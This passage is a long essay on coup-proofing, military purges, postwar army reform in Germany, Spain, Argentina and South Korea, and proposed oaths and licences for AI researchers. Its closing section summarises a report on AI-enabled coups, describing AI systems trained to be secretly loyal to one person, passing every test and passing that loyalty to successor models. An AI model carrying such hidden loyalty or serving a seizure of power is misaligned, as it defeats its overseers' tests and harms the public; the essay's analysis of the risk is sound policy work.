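De Bruin credits Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* with helping to show that coup-proofing can make armies fight worse. Talmadge compared North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, examining how each army promoted, trained and commanded its men. Iraq is an especially useful case because the same dictator changed his methods during one war. Saddam had promoted officers for loyalty and kept close control of operations from Baghdad. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he promoted more capable commanders, allowed more realistic training and gave officers more freedom. In April 1988 his army retook Faw within two days. Better officers were only part of the reason, since Iraq also used chemical weapons and Iran was exhausted by then. But Saddam's changes fit the model's prediction of what a ruler does when he starts to fear defeat more than he fears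 his generals.

Turkey's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, kept Fevzi Çakmak, a loyal officer with no political ambitions, as chief of the general staff. Çakmak held the post for 22 years and reportedly disliked his men even reading newspapers, in case they became interested in politics. No coup took place under him, but Esen writes that the army fell behind in tactics and equipment, and that junior officers resented their poor prospects.

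Joseph Stalin went much further. His police arrested or otherwise repressed over half of the 1,844 Soviet army officers who held a general's rank before the purge of 1937 and 1938, and executed at least 780, including three of the five highest-ranked, according to a study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The study found that senior men, some ethnic minorities and officers with past foreign contacts were more at risk. The economists who compiled the data saw no sign of an actual conspiracy, so they concluded that Stalin was forestalling future coups.

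They also found that younger officers were much more likely to suffer than older ones of the same rank and party history. An officer who had reached a given rank young had usually risen fast, so they take this as evidence that Stalin targeted the most competent. In 1941 the army was more likely to promote younger men, other things equal, which supports their reading. But youth is an imperfect measure of ability, since some of these men may have risen fast because they had a powerful patron, and fallen when he did.

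It is harder to say how much the purge contributed to the defeats of 1941. HistoryNet notes that Soviet commanders quickly blamed the purge once Stalin was dead, and they had an interest in doing so. The army had also roughly tripled in size in the few years before the German invasion, which would have left it short of experienced officers even without the purge. By 1940 it had reinstated about a third of the officers dismissed.

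Fear affected ordinary soldiers too. *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2024) uses more than 100 million declassified Red Army personnel records from the Second World War. Soldiers from places with more repression before the war were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they won fewer decorations for bravery. *Fratricidal Coercion* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025) reports a similar pattern in divisions with larger contingents from the NKVD, Stalin's secret police. Fewer men in those divisions deserted or surrendered, but more died and fewer won medals for valour. Medals depend on a commander's recommendation, so part of the difference may reflect whom commanders trusted. Still, both studies suggest that frightened soldiers obey more and show less initiative, which a soldier needs to refuse an unlawful order.

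### Who took the dirty work in Argentina?

In Argentina, ambition seems to have had the same effect on officers that fear had in the Red Army. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel studied all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983, a period that includes the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983. The army's Intelligence Battalion 601 acted as secret police. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describe the battalion's role in forced disappearances.

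An officer who had done badly at the academy had little chance of promotion and a good chance of dismissal. According to DW, Scharpf and Gläßel found that the worse an officer performed, the more likely he was to join the secret police. Those who joined then rose faster and outlasted better-qualified colleagues. Gläßel and Scharpf argue that such men take on burdensome secret police work to save their careers, so a regime does not need sadists or fanatics to staff its torture centres. In University Post's *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common*, Scharpf extends the argument to other people whose jobs are at risk and who are willing to act brutally to keep them.

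Most of the officers' academy marks date from before the dictatorship, so service in the battalion cannot have caused them. But the records don't show why officers joined. Commanders may have sent weak officers to the battalion to get rid of them, and some of those officers may also have believed in the regime. Either way, the better officers could avoid the work, and it continued without them. A norm that most officers hold will not prevent repression if the ruler needs only a few hundred men and can offer the work to those with the poorest prospects.

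Careerists are less useful to a ruler who looks likely to fall. An officer who tortures to get promoted has no reason to stay with a government that will soon be unable to promote him, unless he expects its successor to put him on trial. Officers hold out longer if they share the ruler's sect or fear his opponents, as the core of Syria's army did.

### Turkey before and after 2016

When Turkey's Democratic Party won power in 1950, it retired 16 generals and 150 colonels after rumours that senior commanders had pledged support to the defeated president, İsmet İnönü. Prime Minister Adnan Menderes, who once boasted that he could run the army with non-commissioned officers, promoted officers who favoured his party. The retirements and promotions protected him only against his generals. According to Esen, junior and middle-ranking officers were angry that partisan promotions had made their seniors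 sycophants and blocked their own careers. Some of them got into the personnel department and posted fellow plotters to key positions, including the presidential guard. The plotters overthrew Menderes in May 1960.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's purge after the failed coup of July 2016 reached much further down the ranks. Within two weeks, the government had discharged 149 generals and admirals, more than two-fifths of the total. It closed the military academies, expelled about 16,000 cadets, and put officer training under a new university attached to the defence ministry. By the end of the state of emergency in 2018, it had also dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree. Many had taken no part in the coup but lost their jobs over alleged links to the preacher Fethullah Gülen. The authorities accepted evidence such as an account at a particular bank as proof of these links.

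The air force lost so many pilots in the purge that the government invited former pilots back. But the purge did not cripple the army, which invaded northern Syria only six weeks after the coup. The effect on norms is harder to see, because an officer who has learned to respect civilian control will behave the same as one who is personally loyal to Erdoğan, or merely afraid, until a president orders something plainly illegal.

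### Selection works faster than training

Cadets who learn a norm at an academy take decades to become generals, but a ruler can replace the current generals in an afternoon. He may not have to dismiss anyone if he controls promotions. Suppose half of an army's colonels would refuse an unlawful order, the ruler knows which ones, and he fills each general's post from a random shortlist of three colonels. He has to appoint a refuser only if all three are refusers, which happens one time in eight, so about 12 per cent of the new generals would be refusers. If he chose his top commanders from these generals in the same way, only about 0.2 per cent of them would be refusers.

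In practice, rulers do not know for certain which officers would refuse to help them seize power, so some who would refuse will keep their posts by staying quiet. But the officers known for their principles do the most to discourage a seizure of power, and they are also the easiest for a ruler to identify. Those who hid their views may still refuse when ordered to take part, though each will expect to be the only one.

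### When a government should remove officers

Elected leaders still need the power to remove officers, because they do not control their army if they cannot dismiss a general who obstructs lawful policy. İnönü, back in office as prime minister, purged Colonel Talat Aydemir after his failed coup in 1962. In 1969 another prime minister, Süleyman Demirel, forced the chief of the general staff, Cemal Tural, to retire for interfering in politics. Few democrats would object to either decision. In Weimar Germany, removing officials left over from the empire seems to have made democracy more stable. And in 2016 the Turkish government had just survived a coup attempt by serving generals, so it was bound to dismiss many officers.

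A leader who is preparing a self-coup will describe his removals in the same terms, and people have argued over whether the dismissals of American generals since 2025 are of this kind. The reasons for a dismissal give some indication of its purpose. Aydemir lost his post because of his actions, whereas many of the officials dismissed in Turkey were removed over supposed personal connections. It also matters whether a dismissed officer can appeal to someone independent. Turkey set up a commission to review dismissals only in 2017, and it reinstated about 18,000 of the some 127,000 people who applied.

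When a leader dismisses a general, his choice of successor may be the best evidence of his purpose. If he appoints the officer whom the ordinary promotion system would have picked, other officers learn that obstruction ends careers. If he instead passes over a dozen better-qualified officers to appoint an ally, they learn that he rewards loyalty, and the ambitious ones will start to display it.

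## Can a military ethos be rebuilt after dictatorship?

A democratic government that replaces a dictator inherits the officers he promoted. It needs most of them to keep an army, and it can't be sure which ones will obey it. West Germany was unusual in starting without an army, because the Allies had dissolved the Wehrmacht in 1945 and the country did not rearm for ten years. But when it did, nearly everyone who knew how to command a division had learned under Hitler.

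### The citizen in uniform

In October 1950 fifteen former Wehrmacht officers met at Himmerod monastery in the Eifel hills to plan a new German force. Their memorandum first outlined Innere Führung (roughly "inner leadership"), the Bundeswehr doctrine that treats the soldier as a citizen in uniform bound by law and conscience. The officers wanted to create something fundamentally new, but they also wanted the Western powers to release Germans convicted of war crimes and to stop the "defamation" of the German soldier. The historian Bald, in *Die gespaltene Ausrichtung der Bundeswehr*, sees the memorandum as a compromise between reformers and traditionalists that has troubled the doctrine ever since.

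Wolf Graf von Baudissin, a former staff officer in Rommel's Afrika Korps, took charge of the reform in May 1951. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, ranks him with the great Prussian reformers, though he was its first director. According to the Bundeswehr's official history, *Innere Führung und Staatsbürger in Uniform im Wandel*, the concept starts from a conflict between an army's need for obedience and a democracy's need for free citizens. Baudissin wanted soldiers to keep their civil rights wherever military service allowed it, and to obey because they understood what they were defending.

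The Soldiers' Act of 1956 turned this into law. Soldiers could vote and stand for election, which the Reichswehr had forbidden, and civilian courts could try them. They may not campaign for a party on duty, but the act requires them to actively defend the free democratic order. The government's draft, printed by the Bundestag as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten*, placed the section on commitment to that order two sections before the one on obedience. German soldiers are therefore supposed to be neutral between parties but not between democracy and its opponents, a distinction Seeckt's army did not make.

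### The pledge and the limits of obedience

Recruits doing voluntary military service promise to serve the Federal Republic faithfully and bravely defend the right and freedom of the German people. According to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, career and fixed-term soldiers swear an oath in the same words. The text mentions neither the constitution nor any leader.

*Ein problematischer Eid* (2005), by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, objects that the Bundeswehr oath is vaguer than the Weimar one, and that the Nazis also replaced the constitution with the people in the soldiers' oath in 1933. It adds that Prussia promised its soldiers an oath to the constitution in 1848 but withdrew the promise in 1851 because officers feared that soldiers would discuss orders in a crisis instead of obeying them. The Bundeswehr answers that soldiers owe loyalty to the democratic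 order itself rather than "only formally" to a constitution. That answer has some force, since Hitler never formally repealed the Weimar constitution. But the oath does not mention the constitution, so a recruit who remembers only the ceremony will not remember promising to defend it.

The rules on orders are more precise. Recruits learn them in basic training from slides such as the Bundeswehr's *Befehl und Gehorsam*, which sort orders as follows.

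| Kind of order | What the soldier does |
|---|---|
| Lawful | Obeys |
| Breaks a law, a service regulation or a minor rule of international law, but is not a crime | Obeys first, then complains |
| Has no official purpose, violates human dignity or asks too much of him | May refuse |
| Would make him commit a crime or a serious breach of international law | Must refuse |

Under these rules a soldier would have to refuse an order to drag deputies out of the Bundestag, because using force to overturn the constitutional order is high treason. An order to block a road nearby would probably be binding. The slides also describe "dangerous" orders, which fall in between, such as a squad leader telling a driver to cross a junction at a red light. If a crime such as killing somebody is only a remote possibility, the driver obeys, but if it is likely, he must refuse. A soldier whose commander sent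 him to parliament at midnight would have to make the same kind of judgement with much less information.

The courts take into account how little soldiers may know. According to a ruling in the law journal HRR-Strafrecht, a crime is obvious if a conscientious average soldier who knew the same facts as the accused would recognise it without further thought. This standard would probably protect subordinates who knew as little as the officers whom South Korean courts acquitted.

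### Classrooms and barracks names

In 1973, the Bundeswehr issued a regulation on political education and founded its own universities. By law, superiors who teach politics may not present only one side of a political question. The Bundeswehr's current regulation on Innere Führung states that soldiers fulfil their mission when they stand up for democracy and human dignity out of inner conviction, which is harder for an army to require than attendance at a class.

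The ministry also regulates which parts of the past soldiers may honour, through decrees on tradition issued in 1965, 1982 and 2018. Under the 2018 decree, neither the Wehrmacht nor East Germany's army can, as an institution, provide a tradition for the Bundeswehr. Units may honour individual members, particularly those who resisted Hitler, after examining each case. The ministry has not always applied such rules strictly. Until 1995, a barracks in Bavaria bore the name of General Eduard Dietl, an early supporter of Hitler. In 2024 the ministry issued guidance that presented several Wehrmacht veterans as models, then withdrew it within weeks, after critics objected.

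### Did it weaken the army?

Traditionalists thought that Baudissin's soldier would be too much of a citizen to fight. In 1969 the army's deputy chief, Major General Helmut Grashey, called Innere Führung a "mask" that the Bundeswehr could now take off. His superior, Albert Schnez, asked politicians in a long study to enable a thorough reform of both the army and society. The government replied in its 1970 White Paper that Innere Führung was essential to the Bundeswehr, and that anyone who rejected it was unfit to command German soldiers.

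The official history attributes this dispute mainly to misunderstanding and says nobody ever questioned the primacy of politics. That is hard to reconcile with Schnez's wish to reform society, which went some way beyond a general's profession. But he asked politicians to make the reforms and did not threaten them.

Baudissin's supporters argue that soldiers who know what they are defending act better on their own. The Bundeswehr relies on such initiative, because its officers are supposed to set an aim and let subordinates choose the method. The Red Army research offers some support, since frightened soldiers there obeyed more but showed less initiative. A traditionalist could answer that the Wehrmacht fought hard without any democratic conviction. The Bundeswehr says the doctrine proved itself in Afghanistan but admits that soldiers who fought there questioned central parts of it. Ehrhart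 (2020), in *Graf Baudissins Konzept der Inneren Führung*, also asks whether the doctrine fits with the quite different ideas of allied armies as NATO and the European Union integrate their commands.

### What soldiers believe and what some of them do

Asking soldiers whether they accept Innere Führung is a poor way to find out how many do, because the White Paper made rejecting it a disqualification for command. The Bundeswehr's survey of late 2022 is more useful because it asked about particular attitudes. Besides the 0.4 per cent of soldiers with consistent right-wing extremist views, it found consistently chauvinist attitudes in 6.4 per cent and consistently xenophobic ones in 3.5 per cent, according to DW. A reviewer in the political monthly Blätter describes the study as a detailed account of soldiers' attitudes rather than a measure of extremism.

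Scandals in elite units have done more damage to the Bundeswehr's reputation. In 2020 the defence minister disbanded a company of the KSK commandos after details emerged of a 2017 party at which soldiers allegedly gave Hitler salutes and threw pigs' heads. Current and former soldiers also belonged to a nationwide network of armed survivalists, discovered in 2017, that investigators suspected of planning a coup. In December 2022 police arrested members of a group that prosecutors accused of planning to storm the Bundestag. The suspects included a former paratroop commander and a serving member of the KSK.

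The largest recent case concerns Parachute Regiment 26 in Zweibrücken, which has about 1,700 soldiers. Two women serving there complained to the Bundestag's commissioner for the armed forces in June 2025, according to Euronews (2025). The resulting investigation covered more than 200 alleged offences, including Nazi salutes, antisemitism, sexual assault and drug use, according to JNS. Avaz's *Njemačka vojska otpušta devet padobranaca zbog desničarskog ekstremizma* reports that the army dismissed nine soldiers and passed 16 files to civilian prosecutors. By June 2026, 59 people were accused, according to Stern's *Nach Fallschirmjäger-Skandal jetzt 59 Beschuldigte* (2026).

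The regiment's commander lost his post, and his replacement is also a paratrooper. The newspaper FAZ (2025) reports the view that the regiment would not have accepted anybody else. If so, its members were more loyal to the paratroops than to the army's rules, and a few hundred such men could matter a great deal in a coup. More encouragingly, the women could go to somebody outside the chain of command. According to a paper before the Bundestag, superiors and the internal reporting system failed.

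The same paper reports 333 extremism-related incidents across the force in the latest annual count, the most since 2016. Better reporting may account for some of the rise. According to the defence ministry (BMVg), the legislature also added a new ground for dismissal to the Soldiers' Act in 2023, covering soldiers hostile to the constitution.

### Spain, Argentina and South Korea

Spain had to reform an army that was still intact. A military court gave General Armada six years for his part in the attempted coup of 1981, and the Supreme Court raised the sentence to thirty in 1983. Officers planned another coup for the eve of the October 1982 election, but the authorities discovered the plan in time. The Socialists who won that election put the chiefs of staff clearly under the defence minister in 1984, cut the officer corps through early retirement and moved units away from the cities. Spain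 had joined NATO in May 1982, which gave its officers work abroad. In 1986 parliament readmitted the officers whom the army had expelled ten years earlier for belonging to a secret democratic association. By about 1990, few Spaniards still worried about a coup.

Argentina's junta gave up power after losing the Falklands war in 1982. Elections were held in October 1983, and two years later a civilian court convicted five former commanders, including Jorge Videla, who was sentenced to life. As prosecutors turned to lower ranks, officers staged barracks revolts in April 1987 and twice in 1988. They demanded an end to the trials and a new army leadership rather than power for themselves, and they got much of what they wanted. Congress passed a law excusing most officers who had acted under orders, and President Carlos Menem later pardoned the commanders. But when officers rebelled again in December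 1990, the army put them down by force.

In April 1995, twelve years after the return to democracy, the chief of Argentina's army, General Martín Balza, admitted on television that the army had tortured and killed people under the dictatorship. He said that nobody has to obey an immoral order and that anyone who does commits an offence. Argentina's military ethos faced something like a test in December 2001. The economy collapsed, police killed dozens of people during riots, and the country went through five presidents in two weeks, but the army stayed in its barracks.

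South Korea moved much faster. Members of Hanahoe, a secret society of military academy graduates formed around Chun Doo-hwan, had helped one another into the key commands and carried out his 1979 coup. Kim Young-sam, the first civilian president in three decades, took office in February 1993. Eleven days later he dismissed the army's chief of staff and the head of the military security service, both Hanahoe members, before the society could organise a response. Within months he had removed most of its generals from important posts.

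The purge broke up one network but did not prevent another from forming. By 2024 President Yoon's defence minister and his counterintelligence commander had both graduated from his high school. The soldiers who moved slowly at the National Assembly that December had trained in an army that had changed since the dictatorship, but some of the generals who sent them had again risen through personal ties.

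### Myanmar

Myanmar's generals kept control of their own reform. The constitution they wrote in 2008 made the armed forces mainly responsible for safeguarding it and gave them a role in national political leadership. They got a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any amendment, and their commander chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Civilians could not dismiss the old officers or control promotions, and no court tried anyone for the repression of earlier decades. In 2014 British instructors gave some officers a course on the role of armed forces in a democracy. In February 2021, after Aung San Suu Kyi's party won a second landslide, the army arrested her and took power. It justified the coup by alleging election fraud and citing the constitution's emergency provisions.

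### What did the work?

Teaching seems to have followed civilian control rather than created it. The Bundeswehr had obeyed elected governments for 17 years when it issued its regulation on political education, and its deputy army chief had recently called the doctrine a mask. Balza spoke more than four years after the army had defeated its last rebels. Teaching may still have helped later officers see civilian control as normal, but that effect is harder to date.

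Trials were not essential either. Spain never tried Franco's officers for what they had done under him, and in Argentina the trials provoked revolts, although they also taught officers that members of a dictatorship could later be punished. Defeat discredited the German and Argentine armies, but Spain and South Korea rebuilt their armies' ethos without one. Alliance membership gave Spanish officers a new purpose, but South Korea was already an American ally during its two successful coups. Argentina's army stayed out of politics during the economic crisis of 2001, so prosperity can't explain its restraint.

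All four successful countries took control of senior appointments away from the old officers. A West German committee screened candidates for colonel and above and rejected some of them. The Bundeswehr did the same with East Germany's army after 1990, when it retrained about 25,000 willing soldiers and permanently kept roughly 11,000. Control of appointments fits the timing better than teaching does, but four successes and one failure can't prove that it was decisive, and dictators use the same method.

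How long each country took depends on what you measure. South Korea broke up Hanahoe within months, Argentina took seven years to end the revolts, and Spain took about ten to stop fearing a coup. Germany took longest. The doctrine was still in dispute twenty years after Himmerod, and about thirty years passed before nearly all the officers trained under Hitler had retired.

Germany's ethos has never faced a coup attempt that could test it. West Germany was prosperous, its governments were widely accepted, its combat forces were assigned to NATO, and large American, British and French garrisons stood nearby, so a general who wanted power had almost no chance of seizing it. Chancellors have had little use for a self-coup, because a chancellor governs with a majority in the Bundestag and loses office if a rival wins that majority. The ethos may also have discouraged some officers from considering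 a coup, but there would be no record of this. The group arrested in 2022 seems to have recruited very few serving soldiers, but its plot was so clearly going to fail that even an unprincipled officer would have stayed out unless he was devoted to its cause.

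## Would an oath or professional code change what AI researchers do?

The Bundeswehr could teach its doctrine to every recruit because a ministry and the Soldiers' Act gave it the authority to do so. Nobody has that authority over AI researchers, who work for competing companies in several countries. Most people who want to give them an oath have borrowed from medicine, where doctors have long sworn versions of the Hippocratic oath.

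### What the proposals would bind people to

The law professor Sharma makes the most demanding proposal in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence, which would require standardised training and proof of competence. Engineers would write the technical and ethical standards and police one another. Sharma starts from harms such as wrongful arrests, suicides after conversations with chatbots, and the diagnostic tools that developers rushed out during the covid-19 pandemic. A review of 62 of those tools found none fit for clinical use. A licence for commercial products might not cover a system that a company keeps for its own use, where a plot to seize power would be easiest to hide.

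The Oxford Oath requires much less. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), a group of theologians and others, began work on it after people in the industry asked for ethical guidance, according to Drake (2026), *Why does the world need an AI Oath?*. The draft in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* has nine short commitments, including to approach the work with humility and to "make my work governable". People would make them before witnesses, in a religious or a secular form. The group is still revising the oath and hopes to form a fellowship of those who have sworn it. It is also collecting signatures for a companion letter, the *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, which listed 97 in late May 2026. Signatories promise that when conscience and their profession conflict, they will "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", which commits them at most to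 speaking up, not to refusing.

In a Time article, *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Suskind (2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Engineers would promise, among other things, not to create tools "that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed". *The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (Gams, 2025) lists seven commitments for scientists in general and gives examples of work to refuse, such as fully autonomous weapons for use against people.

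In 1985 and 1986, thousands of American academics pledged not to take money for research on President Ronald Reagan's missile shield, but other researchers did the work. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, called for a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) reports that 3,806 individuals and 274 companies and organisations had signed a pledge by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute against lethal autonomous weapons.

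| Proposal | Who would administer it | Cost of a breach | Nearest it comes to seizures of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for AI engineers | Bodies run by the profession | Loss of the right to work | Depends on the standards engineers write |
| Oxford Oath | OCTAI, perhaps later a fellowship | None stated | Keeping one's work "governable" |
| Hinton Oath | Nobody named | None stated | No tools beyond human control |
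| Oath of Researchers and Developers | Fellow researchers | Removal from scientific ranks, in extreme cases from all positions | No decisive role for AI in using nuclear weapons |
| Autonomous weapons pledge | Future of Life Institute collects signatures | None | No machine should decide to kill a person |

Neither the three oaths nor the weapons pledge forbids helping someone seize power. The clauses about control may not help, because an AI system that perfectly obeys a would-be dictator is easy for him to oversee and control. An engineer who built one could claim to have kept the Hinton Oath. A general promise to avoid harm should rule this out, but people who seize power usually say they are preventing harm, as the generals did in Turkey and Brazil.

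### Do people who swear behave differently?

Most experiments on oaths test whether people will lie for small sums of money, which is very different from helping to overthrow a government. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues had 240 people play a game in which a computer rolled a die and showed only them the result. Each then reported the result, truthfully or not, to another player, who had to guess the number. Depending on the round, a successful lie could benefit the liar, the other player, both or neither. Before the game, the experimenters asked half of the 240 to sign a "solemn oath" to tell the truth throughout, and 115 of these 120 signed.

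When the instructions described the game neutrally, people lied 34.2 per cent of the time without the oath and 30.4 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the instructions called a false message a lie, the rates were 25.4 and 17.1 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Without the oath, this change in wording reduced lying by 8.8 percentage points, about as much as adding the oath to the new wording did. In the neutral version, people who lied under oath typically took six seconds longer to decide than people who lied without one, so they seem to have noticed the conflict with their oath and lied anyway.

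An engineer asked to help with a self-coup will probably be told only that a ministry needs special access to a model, or that the usual monitoring has to be off for a week. If the experiment is any guide, an oath would work better if it named acts like these in advance.

The oath's effect also depended on the kind of lie. When lies were labelled as lies, the oath cut selfish ones by about half, from 35 to 16.7 per cent, but cut lies that benefited both players by less than two-fifths, from 60 to 36.7 per cent. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a sharper contrast, although its overall drop in lying, from 56 to 41 per cent, is only weakly significant. The contrast is discouraging because people who help with a seizure of power may well believe that everyone will benefit.

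The largest test, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tried 21 differently worded oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could evade tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The study's preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, reported that neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, so anyone drafting one for AI researchers should test the wording. Another set of experiments, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, found a smaller average effect of about an eighth of a standard deviation, and in one experiment the oath made people more dishonest.

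In 2012 Lisa Shu, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and others reported that people were more honest if they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. This famous result should not be used as evidence here. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers showed that some of its evidence, mileage figures from a car insurer's customers, was fabricated. Some older articles, such as *Please be Honest and Provide Evidence*, still present the finding as sound.

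### Dutch bankers and American programmers

Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone working in the financial sector to swear or promise to behave ethically and put the customer's interest at the centre. Employees can face sanctions for breaking the oath. In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (2022), Weitzel and Kirchler sent 51 trained actors posing as customers to 201 bank branches. Each said they wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car and had €12,000 in savings with no particular use for it. Using the savings was clearly cheaper for the customer, but a loan earned money for the bank.

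Without any reminder, 46.3 per cent of advisers favoured the loan. When the customer began by mentioning the oath and asking what it was for, 29.9 per cent did. When the customer instead asked how the bank protected its clients, without mentioning the oath, 35.8 per cent did, which was not a statistically significant drop. With 67 advisers in each group, the true effect of mentioning the oath could be anything from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points. Dutch regulators and policy experts had expected the reminders to have a larger effect.

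All these advisers had already sworn the oath, so the study can show the effect of a reminder but not of the oath itself. But nearly half of them pushed the loan despite having sworn the oath. The reminder also came from the person bad advice would hurt. The potential victims of a secret project to seize power would not be there to remind anyone.

A code that nobody swears to may have even less effect. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society for computing. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone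 then chose what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to take an employer's data home to finish some work. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals.

The code could still have a modest effect, because the sample was small, participants only said what they would do, and even the comparison group had heard that ethics mattered. Several earlier studies in business found fewer unethical choices when people saw a code, while others found no change. One situation in the study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during inspections. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal was willing to write such software. Those students may have been more ethical or better informed to begin with, but the result suggests that teaching engineers about real cases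 may help, as South Korea's defence ministry wanted to do in lessons on unlawful orders.

### What a licence adds to a promise

Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* points out that real-world oaths often come with penalties, so it is hard to say how much the promise itself changes behavior. According to D'Agostino, most medical schools no longer require students to recite the Hippocratic oath. A licensing board can still stop a doctor who never recited it from practising. An AI company can only dismiss an engineer, who may then join a rival.

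Licensing can also make professionals who refuse harder to replace. In February 2006, two anaesthesiologists withdrew hours before California was due to execute Michael Morales. They withdrew because a court had approved a procedure under which they might have had to intervene if he woke up. The state could not find another licensed professional willing to take part. California has executed nobody since, partly because of lawsuits and, later, a governor's moratorium.

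But governments can overrule a profession. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board warned doctors that it might discipline them for taking part in executions. The state's prison department sued, and in 2009 the state supreme court ruled that the board had no such power, because the law required a doctor to be present. A government that wanted AI engineers to help it seize power could try to overrule their professional code in the same way, if it had time.

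A closer parallel is the rule that lawyers may not help a client do something they know to be criminal, even if the client is a president. In June 2021 a New York court suspended Rudy Giuliani's licence over false statements he had made about the 2020 election while representing Donald Trump, and in July 2024 it disbarred him. The punishment came too late to affect the dispute, so it could only deter other lawyers from doing the same.

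Professional rules can also protect someone who refuses to break them. In 1992 New York's highest court let the lawyer Howard Wieder sue the firm that had dismissed him after he insisted on reporting a colleague's misconduct. The judges reasoned that the firm had hired him to practise law, which he could do only by following the profession's rules. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company in New Jersey, refused to continue work on a medicine because it contained a lot of saccharin, and argued that the Hippocratic oath forbade her to go on. In 1980 the state's supreme court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but found nothing in the oath clear enough to protect her. A researcher who cited the Oxford Oath in court would probably have the same trouble.

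### Why software engineers have no licence

American states license engineers too, and a licensed engineer has to approve the plans for a public bridge. But most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so many American engineers never need a licence. A similar exemption for company employees would cover nearly everyone who builds advanced AI.

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM opposed the idea the following year, arguing that the field had no settled body of knowledge to examine people on, so a licence would give the public false assurance. A national licensing exam for software engineers opened in 2013, but only 81 people took it before the organisers dropped it in 2019. Employers did not ask for the licence, and software engineers could work without it. Canadian provinces regulate the title of engineer more strictly than most places, but in 2023 Alberta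 let software workers use it without a licence.

The same argument has returned with AI. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has considered treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, but he doubts that this suits AI engineers, because their field is so new and they agree on so few standards. Sharma answers that the lack of standards is a reason to create the profession, since its institutions would force engineers to settle on some. That is plausible for testing medical software, but to guard against seizures of power, engineers would need only a short list of forbidden acts rather than a large body of technical knowledge.

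### Vagueness, display and control of the profession

Several people who spoke to D'Agostino thought an oath would achieve little. John Nosta, a health technology adviser, called it "more of a 'feel good' tactic than a practical solution". Others thought the field was too varied for anyone to define a single oath. Some doctors in Nazi Germany experimented on prisoners despite the Hippocratic tradition. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist, replied that AI researchers need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects, so an oath would at least formalise what the community expects of them.

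The experiments partly support both sides. Some oaths change behaviour a little, so they are not only for show, but signing one takes almost no effort and reveals little about what the signatory would do under pressure. The vagueness of professional codes is partly deliberate. According to Communications of the ACM, the revisers of the ACM code replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" to offer guidance rather than rigid rules. Broad wording allows people with different views to sign the same text, but they may later disagree about what it means.

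A licence would have more effect and could do more damage. Established companies can pay for training and compliance more easily than start-ups or volunteers, and professional bodies gain influence when employers require their standards. *Open letter calls for AI to be recognised as force for good*, from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, asks for professional standards and a code of conduct in AI roles, and denies that AI is an existential threat. Sharma instead expects licensing to weaken the large companies by moving control over AI design from them to their engineers. Limiting the requirement to people who can alter or deploy the most capable systems would spare most newcomers, but employees of a few companies would then control the profession.

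Peer discipline can become partisan too. Gams wants researchers who break the oath excluded from influential positions, and his examples go beyond fraud and weapons to include statements about biological sex and an editor who ridiculed voters after an American election. People who disagree with Gams on such matters would have good reason to fear a board that shared his views. Officers who removed colleagues on similar grounds would be abandoning nonpartisanship in the name of professional standards.

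A government planning a self-coup could use the same power to take away the licences of engineers likely to refuse, much as the Nazis removed judges and officials under a law that claimed to restore professionalism. A licensing body could resist this better if the government did not appoint its members and engineers could appeal to an independent court. Neither safeguard would help much once the government controlled the courts.

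## Could AI researchers be relied on to refuse a seizure of power?

An oath or a licence can restrain a seizure of power only while the plotters need the people it binds. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, published the report *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that plotters may one day need hardly anyone.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

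According to Forethought, AI could make refusal by soldiers, officials or workers irrelevant in several ways. A leader could replace people with AI systems that openly obey him, such as military robots that put a president's orders above the law. Someone at an AI company could train a system to be secretly loyal to that person, so that it passes every test and serves them later. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

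These dangers can build on one another. A chief executive might replace his researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually an army would buy robots those successors had designed, without any other human having to know about the loyalty.

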